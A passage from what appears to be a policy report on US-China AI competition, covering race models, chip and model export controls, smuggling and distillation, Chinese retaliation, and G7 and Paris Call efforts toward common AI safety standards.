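These figures illustrate how the model works and are not estimates for China. Roussel and colleagues treat the race as a single decision by two states that agree about the danger. They expect that more competitors would make pausing harder.

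*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a player decides whether to deploy first. Greater danger therefore does not deter racing, and it widens the range of conditions in which players deploy despite an expected loss. The two models differ largely in what restraint can achieve. A state that expects its rival to run the same risk anyway gains little safety by stopping, whereas in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause makes the state's own victory safe. If the bleaker model is closer to the truth, persuading China that AI is dangerous would not be enough. An agreement would have to change what each side gained by moving first, which strengthens the case for a trade penalty.

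### What worries Beijing

In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) argues that American safety experts too often assume that China shares their concerns. Chinese leaders and the founders of Chinese AI companies do not generally describe superhuman AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Chinese companies also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they think any runaway AI development is still far off. Policymakers seem to agree, and they focus on securing supply chains and spreading AI through the economy.

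The Chinese government worries more about political and social harm. Chan's examples include deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that give the "wrong" answer about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, psychological dependence, danger to children, and unrest that could threaten the Communist Party. Its rules reflect these concerns. Developers must register most new public models and put them through a series of tests before release. They must also label AI-generated content, and the rules limit how humanlike a chatbot may be.

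Chan sees limited signs of change on cybersecurity and loss of control. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the head of China's main security agency issued a rare warning that critical infrastructure was vulnerable to attacks using AI. An American security company then used AI to build an experimental tool that could rapidly take over accounts on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users. On loss of control, Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face, Xi mentioned the risk in July, and a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration later warned of "extreme loss of control".

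In the race model's terms, C appears to be lower in Beijing than in American laboratories, but rising. If Chan is right that Chinese companies think runaway AI is distant partly because they lack chips, then chip controls also reduce their fear of it. The controls would widen the gap and lower C, both of which make a laggard less willing to pause.

A trade threat cannot make anyone more afraid of AI, and it could make Chinese officials less afraid if they came to see the warnings as a pretext. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face seem to have done more to change minds, which suggests that Washington should share what it learns from them. It should also ask first for what China already has reason to want. Chan would have each side begin by acknowledging how the other sees the risks, then look for common interests in dealing with terrorists or rogue AI systems. Protecting infrastructure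 from AI agents is an easier request than slowing AI self-improvement, which Chinese officials do not expect soon.

### Keeping safety talks apart from trade

Catherine Thorbecke opposes the kind of bargain Goldstein and Salib want. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, she argues that the US and China should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest and not exchange tariff truces or chip access for promises about shared dangers. She wants each side to understand enough of the other's fears and precautions that neither assumes the worst. Much of this understanding could come from informal meetings. Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen since 2023.

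Her main reason is Chinese suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. In July Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept". When the American executives called for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Mark Beall recalls in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* that he told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban crisis of 1962 to work towards coordinating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets.

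A trade threat would seem to confirm the suspicion. It would also tie the safety agreement to the wider economic relationship, so a dispute over tariffs or soybeans could bring down both. Trade can also displace AI from a meeting's agenda. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a strongly critical opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that the September summit dealt mainly with trade and resources.

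Goldstein and Salib's premise is part of the answer. Talks can reveal what each side fears, but they do not make an unattractive deal attractive. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is even more pessimistic. It says Beijing has little willingness to make and keep robust AI commitments, and recommends combining targeted dialogue with maximum pressure. Washington also cannot keep export controls out of AI talks by itself. The Chinese delegation raised them at the 2024 Geneva meeting.

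The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they have different agreements in mind. Thorbecke's approach suits a hotline, incident reports and exchanges between researchers, which require little of each government and which a trade dispute could easily spoil. Pacing would require China to give up progress it values, and mutual visibility alone does not compensate for that. It makes sense to protect the less demanding agreements from trade disputes now, and to bring trade into negotiations only if a later American government seeks a real limit and is ready to accept the same one.

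Washington might have time to try persuasion before making threats. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American work, about twice the present gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy and might slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably restrict its own companies without losing its lead or needing an agreement with China. This would not commit China to anything, but Washington could show that it had accepted the limit before asking China to do the same.

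## US controls on China's access to chips and models

Goldstein and Salib's trade threat is still an idea, but the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Those controls are the nearest thing to a test of what technological isolation does to a capable rival. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the Commerce Department wanted to stop China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces. The controls were not meant to win a safety treaty, and China could not have ended them by accepting safety rules, so its failure to accept any is not evidence that chips make a poor bargaining tool. The controls do show how much losing access to chips slows a rival, how the rival adapts and how it retaliates.

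### From banned chips to rented ones

The US rules of October 2022 covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The equipment controls depend on allies, because only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines. Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own equipment exports in 2023. That October, the United States added more machines to its list, apparently to match theirs. It also restricted weaker chips and required licences for shipments to more countries that might pass chips on to China.

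In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the three-tier "diffusion" rule, which would have extended the controls to the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could have bought chips without a licence, while many other countries would have faced a national cap. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply with most of it, but kept the older controls on China.

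Policy towards China then changed repeatedly. In April 2025 Washington began to require a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but in July it agreed to let sales resume. In January 2026 it allowed case-by-case sales of the more powerful H200, one generation behind Nvidia's best. These sales could reduce the supply of chips to American AI companies. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which use the same scarce memory.

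The latest rule, in force since November 19, 2026, restricts Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips. They could not buy the best chips, but they could pay to use them in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company access to more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now require licences too, although none of these countries is an American adversary.

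The US government was divided over restricting remote access to advanced AI chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department credited the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, according to the same paper.

### A tenth of the world's computing power

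Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two separate estimates of China's total. One analyst added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity, and got the equivalent of 2.7 million H100s. A colleague estimated how much computing power China's AI services must be using and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

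The controls are only part of the reason for the shortage. Chinese laboratories also have limited capital, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. But they would have bought more than they have. Smuggled chips can sell in China for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which buyers would not pay if legal chips met the demand.

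In 2025 the chip shortage limited the use of Chinese models more than their quality did. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections. The shortage limited use again in July 2026, when Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions within two days of releasing its Kimi K3 model, according to *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026). Developers can partly avoid this problem by publishing a model's weights, since customers can then run the model on their own chips or on those of an American hosting company.

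### Months behind

Most estimates of the capability gap measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. On this basis, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, at six to seven months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones varied a good deal during 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. After the release of Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the gap had shrunk to a few weeks, according to Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera*. A joint American and British government assessment placed Kimi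 K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimated that the lag could reach nine months.

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Developers can tune a model to published questions, even unintentionally. The measured lag also grows each month without a major Chinese release and drops when one appears, so Fedasiuk's estimate, made days after a launch, looks especially likely to change.

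*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, calls the usual measure of the gap between American and Chinese models backward-looking. It contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to reach today's American level. The forward-looking gap matters more for Amodei's plan because it is how long American laboratories could stop advancing before China caught up. If Chinese progress is slowing, American laboratories have more time than the usual measure suggests.

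Four years of controls have not clearly widened the backward-looking gap. Chinese developers have made up for missing chips through distillation, or learning from American models, which could hide the controls' effect. According to an IFP analysis described by ChinaTalk, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead based on past gains in capabilities from computing power. IFP estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

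A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so as a rule of thumb, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Distillation would then be worth two doublings, or four times as many chips for Chinese laboratories. IFP had little evidence on distillation, mainly experiments by DeepSeek, so the rule is useful for comparing the size of different leaks but not for forecasting.

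### Smuggled, rented and copied

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The first adds up chips that prosecutors and journalists said had disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. It gives about 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each was likely to handle, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

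The central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. By the rule of thumb, losing that third would set Chinese laboratories back about two months, so smuggling seems to have helped them much less than distillation has.

Pressure on a transit country can reduce the flow of chips to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some of the trade may have moved elsewhere. Still, the United States let Malaysia avoid the penalty by meeting a narrow demand that required little sacrifice,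 and it has never made China a similar offer.

Chinese companies got more access to chips by renting them abroad than by smuggling them, and they could mostly rent them openly. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to a rented data centre over the internet could have taken months. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

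The November rule is already affecting plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports, citing a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Capacity in China could not make up the difference, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, although the rule applies there too. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has already missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cut-off. The Commerce Department will consider licences case by case, and existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get one.

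American companies have also been trying to stop distillation. Anthropic found that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. Moonshot has reportedly begun to copy Google's and Meta's models instead. If a company protects only its own models, distillers may switch to copying its competitors' models, so American developers would need common defences.

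Chinese laboratories might also be able to do without American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that Chinese experts could write equivalent training data, and that laboratories prefer distillation mainly because it is cheap and convenient. Distilled data mostly helps early in training, and the largest gains come later, when the model is trained on problems whose answers a computer can check. If that is right, IFP's figure of 6.5 months reflects the time distillation saves today more than a permanent loss to China.

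ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reported reason was to avoid trouble with the White House, and another was that a company that copies can keep narrowing its rivals' lead but will struggle to overtake them.

### Huawei and the chips Beijing turned down

When Washington approved H200 sales in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them to protect its own chip industry. The companies still needed computing power, and 80,000 Hours reports that they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just below the export limits. The Chinese government was evidently willing to accept slower AI development to strengthen Huawei.

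China's apparent blocking of American chips may also have been a bargaining tactic. SemiWiki quotes Chris Miller, author of the semiconductor history *Chip War*, as saying that China has an incentive to look as if it is blocking the chips, partly to make Washington think it doesn't need them. In terms of the joining condition, Beijing would be trying to make the penalty for staying out of an agreement look smaller than it is.

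Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Huawei is still a small producer by world standards. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, about 26 times as much.

The main bottleneck in China's AI chip production is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle. The United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei has been using up its stockpiles of foreign memory, and with only Chinese memory its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China makes, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028. Chinese chipmakers also lack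 ASML's best machines, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own version until after 2030.

These comparisons support the view that the equipment and memory controls are working, but they compare China with a company that is itself growing very fast. For safety, the absolute amount of computing power matters too, because the controls can keep China behind the United States and still let it reach a dangerous level of capability. By the calculation used for MIRI's draft, 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 12 days, ten times the size of training run at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply. Huawei's output for 2026 is nearly nine times that many chips on paper, though its software is less efficient and its customers will use many of the chips to run existing models.

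### Rare earths and China's own controls

China's most effective response was to restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States needed. These metals are used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. On September 29, 2025, Washington extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted companies, which closed a common loophole. Ten days later, China announced export controls on rare earths that covered even foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material.

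After Trump and Xi met in Busan at the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) records the American suspension, which was to last until November 10, 2026. Beijing had stopped an expansion of the controls, but the core restrictions on chips and machines stayed in place. A coalition that wants to increase pressure on China in steps should expect a similar response and would need to prepare its members for it. One purpose of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals.

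Distillation could be the next dispute. American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitment. Bessent then publicly threatened sanctions against companies that stole intellectual property. Unlike the chip ban, this threat came with a demand. Beijing answered that it would take "countermeasures" if Washington used the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

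China is also preparing its own AI export controls. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft covering 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad but not to offer access through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain freely exportable. If Beijing comes to worry about releasing dangerous models, it and Washington would share an interest in limiting exports. The draft would also let Beijing decide which countries get China's best unpublished technology, much as Washington does with US technology.

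### The order that shut out allies

The United States has also restricted access to AI models, and in June 2026 it applied such restrictions to allies and adversaries alike. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

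The government cited national security but did not publish the order. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic suspected a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that no previous government had used export law to control the mere use of an AI model. By the end of June the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners, and Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

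The abandoned diffusion rule had given allies more assurance of access to American models. It required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the government would normally have approved exports to the 18 favoured countries, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025). In June 2026 a British or Japanese company had no such assurance. The suspension was short, but it gave allies a reason to doubt any promise that joining a coalition would bring access to American models. A founding agreement could repair some of the damage by guaranteeing members notice, a hearing and continued access for essential services.

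Many developers now use Chinese models. The browser maker Mozilla found that Chinese companies had built seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla advocates open models, but the traffic figures come from OpenRouter. They measure text processed rather than money spent, so they favour cheap models. Closed models took 96% of revenue there in mid-2025.

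Price and quality could explain all of this shift without the June order. Zhipu announced GLM 5.2 the day after the order at less than a tenth of Fable 5's price, just as many companies were trying to control their AI bills. Kimi K3 followed in July. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) finds Chinese models in use at Airbnb and Coinbase, American companies that have less to fear from an order aimed at foreigners. If the order did have an effect, the use of Chinese models should have risen faster outside the United States than inside it after June 12, and stayed higher once Anthropic's models returned.

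### Does using the controls wear them out?

Supporters of the controls think they preserve American bargaining power. Anthropic argues that closing the remaining leaks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. IFP adds that more exports would not keep China dependent, because Beijing will favour Chinese chips whatever Washington sells, for example by keeping foreign ones out of critical infrastructure. Beijing's refusal of the H200 fits that prediction. Huawei's shortage of memory and machines suggests that China will depend on foreign suppliers for years.

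The opposing view is that every new restriction pushes China to do without the United States. The H20 restrictions gave Huawei customers that Nvidia may not win back. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but expects Chinese AI to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time.

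So far the evidence supports the first view for chipmaking machines and memory, which China cannot replace soon, and the second for finished chips, where Huawei is already winning customers. America's most durable leverage therefore depends largely on the allies that make the machines and memory, which is a reason not to treat those allies as the June order did.

Several developments over the next two years would help to settle the matter.

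| What to watch | If denial preserves leverage | If use wears it out |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained entirely on Chinese chips | Remain far behind, or take much longer to train | Come close to Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips |
| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's | Stays below about 4% | Rises well above Epoch AI's forecasts |
| The capability gap after November 2026 | Widens and stays wide | Widens, then narrows as Chinese chips improve |
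| China's response to an offer of chips | Makes concessions to get them | Refuses to pay for them, even during a shortage |

Chan says the real benchmark is how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thinks 2027 will be critical because it will show whether Huawei's systems can reliably sustain a long training run.

The capability gap will be harder to interpret because the rental rule and the new defences against distillation arrived within months of each other. Comparing companies would help separate their effects. According to Triolo, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind the other two, the rental rule is the more likely cause. If all four slow down together, the defences against distillation probably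 matter more.

None of this would show that Washington can turn a lead into an agreement. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States needs to be before it can slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but they seemed to assume that a bigger lead is always better. A government that thinks this way will always have a reason to put off offering China access to chips in exchange for a treaty.

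Because Washington can withdraw licences for rented computing power, it could use them to find out, at little risk, what China would give in return. It could offer to license a Chinese laboratory's use of an overseas data centre if the laboratory let outside evaluators test the resulting model for biological and cyber risks before release. If Beijing accepted, the controls would have improved safety somewhat. If it refused while Moonshot was short of chips, that would be better evidence than any now available that access to chips cannot secure China's agreement.

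## The G7's attempts at common AI standards

The United States would have to decide which safety tests it wanted before it could offer a Chinese laboratory chips in return for them. Most plans for a coalition assume that democracies will already have agreed on the tests. The G7, which has worked on rules for advanced AI since 2023, is the best place to check that assumption. Its members are the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the European Union also takes part.

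### The Hiroshima code and the missing word

Japan led the G7 in 2023 and started the Hiroshima AI Process a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That October, the members published a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to copy themselves. They should also protect the models from theft, publish the models' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, help people recognise AI-generated content, invest in safety research, and respect personal data and intellectual property.

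Governments agreed on all this quickly, partly because the companies already had. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser to President Biden, as saying that the code was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments the top companies had made to the White House. The code has no size threshold, no result that a model must achieve and no inspector. It lists risks for developers to consider but doesn't define how much risk is too much.

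Since February 2025, developers have been able to publish answers about how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations had done so by April 2025 and 31 by October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Sixty-nine countries and the European Union have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the process. Few of them have a frontier developer, so supporting it requires very little of them.

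At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity that did not contain the word "safety". Kraus finds that the main concerns in it were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. The absence of one word is weak evidence, and the reporting scheme continued that year. But the omission matched American policy under President Trump, and European positions also contributed to it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as France's Mistral, so a different American president would not remove all the disagreement.

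### Lunch at Evian

France held the G7 presidency in 2026. In May the group's digital ministers got no further on common AI standards than agreeing to more talks on "a mutual understanding of AI risk assessment frameworks", according to the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. Two weeks later, an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Euronews (2026) reported that the EU accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to discrimination against trusted partners. By the time the G7 leaders met at Evian on June 15, most of them were at least as worried about losing access to American AI as about its dangers.

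On the last day, the G7 leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with the heads of 11 technology companies. President Macron said afterwards that the G7 would create a platform among "a couple of democracies" to define standards, and that ministers would meet in September to shape it (POLITICO, *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*). He wanted better regulation partly to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes. One participant's notes recorded several mentions of China, which is further reason to doubt that the platform was a first step towards a treaty with China.

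Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reports that Amodei also called for American leadership and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed the United States could lead. Carney compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis to coordinate national regulators, and it reviews its members' rules but cannot fine anyone.

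Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told POLITICO that owning the standards was a way for American companies to become "unassailable" abroad. He summed up their pitch as "Trust us—we'll set standards here, and then we'll export them to you." Mensch competes with those companies, so he has a commercial reason to object. But Washington had cut off its allies' access five days earlier without consulting them, which made American control of the standards look riskier than it had in May.

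The Americans could offer access to their frontier models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that standards could be a "pathway" to continued access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The leaders also discussed letting "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use restricted American models to improve their cyberdefences, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. If access depended on adopting the standards, countries that refused would lose a valuable technology. This would put pressure mainly on allies and middle-income countries. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to sell their models in China, so Beijing would lose nothing more by refusing, although an offer of access might interest it.

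Within a month, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all set out their ideas in writing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the bodies they proposed.

| Author | Existing body it resembles | Who would run it | What could happen to a model or country that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers | Industry pays and the US government oversees | Nothing at first; later, possibly, exclusion from the market |
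| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| Amodei | The US aviation regulator | A US federal agency | The agency could block a model's release from the first day |

All three want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Altman's plan comes closest to the coalition's strategy, because it would certify whole countries and penalise those that failed. It would also give Washington the most power over its allies.

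The leaders agreed to much less. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on AI, in which the leaders ask finance ministers and central banks to discuss AI's opportunities and risks, ask a group of cyber experts to share information and identify best practices, and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph includes no platform, standards body or scheme for trusted partners. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to "common standards in assessments methodologies", which is not in the growth statement. Even that phrase covers only how to test a model, not what should happen if the model fails.

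### From the platform to the Paris Call

The digital ministers did not meet in September. That month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about setting up an international AI safety organisation (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The ministers met online on October 20, for the first time since May, and agreed to consider common methods for assessing risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. The French chair's statement lists a dedicated high-level group as one option for better coordination, which could be useful because four separate G7 groups already handle parts of the problem. This option was the closest thing to Macron's platform four months after Evian, but, as 春夏冬 points out, the ministers did not decide to create the group.

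Macron then tried a wider group, bringing governments, companies and researchers together on November 9 for the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments that signed that day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. Others can still sign.

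The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They will publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers also promise to let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and to have ways of interrupting a model's operation, while governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). These promises are more specific than the Hiroshima code. But each country's authorities still set or recognise the safety standards that developers must obey, and the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes.

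The British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of their governments was on the first list of signatories, which included only two G7 countries. Six days later, all three governments signed a declaration on supply chains under the American-led Pax Silica initiative, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They were therefore willing to sign other joint declarations.

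### Should the standards be compulsory?

Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion, and gives two examples of enforced standards from finance. A country that ignores the standards of the G7's money-laundering task force risks being blacklisted, and national regulators make banks hold the capital that the Basel III rules prescribe. Basel III is the easier model to copy for AI because, as in O'Keefe's plan, an international committee writes the rules and each country puts them into its own law.

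The race model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that a voluntary standard could be enough in Trust, where only fear of pausing alone prevents a joint pause, if each side could see the other keeping it. A company's answers about itself provide little of that assurance. In Subversion, a voluntary standard would fail even if both sides were fully open.

There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary reviews, as Hassabis proposes. No test of whether a developer could lose control of a model is generally accepted, and a law that fixed today's tests might soon require the wrong ones. Governments could learn from a year or two of reviews before deciding what a model must pass. But the voluntary stage may never end. Three years after the Hiroshima summit, the G7 is still collecting voluntary reports. A legal deadline for making reviews compulsory would keep most of the benefit of waiting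 and make it harder to delay indefinitely.

Compulsory rules would not guarantee that countries adopt the same ones either. The EU began to apply most of the final Basel III bank rules in January 2025, while American regulators were still redrafting their version. Brookings also proposes extending AI standards to competition, for example by giving smaller developers access to computing power. That may be good policy, but it would give the US government another reason to refuse, and a coalition concerned with catastrophes could leave it out.

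### The treaty that already exists

Democracies have written a binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. The United States, Canada and Japan helped negotiate the convention, and all three signed, as did Britain and the EU. China, India and Russia could not take part in the negotiations.

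Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that AI respects principles such as transparency, accountability and safety. *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a brief by the Berlin think tank GPPi, identifies two large gaps. The convention exempts national security uses of AI, and each country can decide whether and how to apply the obligations to private companies. Both gaps affect frontier AI, because private companies build the models and armed forces and intelligence services use them. A government could therefore ratify the convention without requiring any tests of frontier models.

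The treaty also has no defined way to check whether members comply. The countries that ratify it will have to design one at a conference after it takes effect. GPPi expects them to face a familiar trade-off, because reporting requirements would improve compliance but might deter new members. To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In December 2025, 15 months after it opened for signature, it had not yet taken effect.

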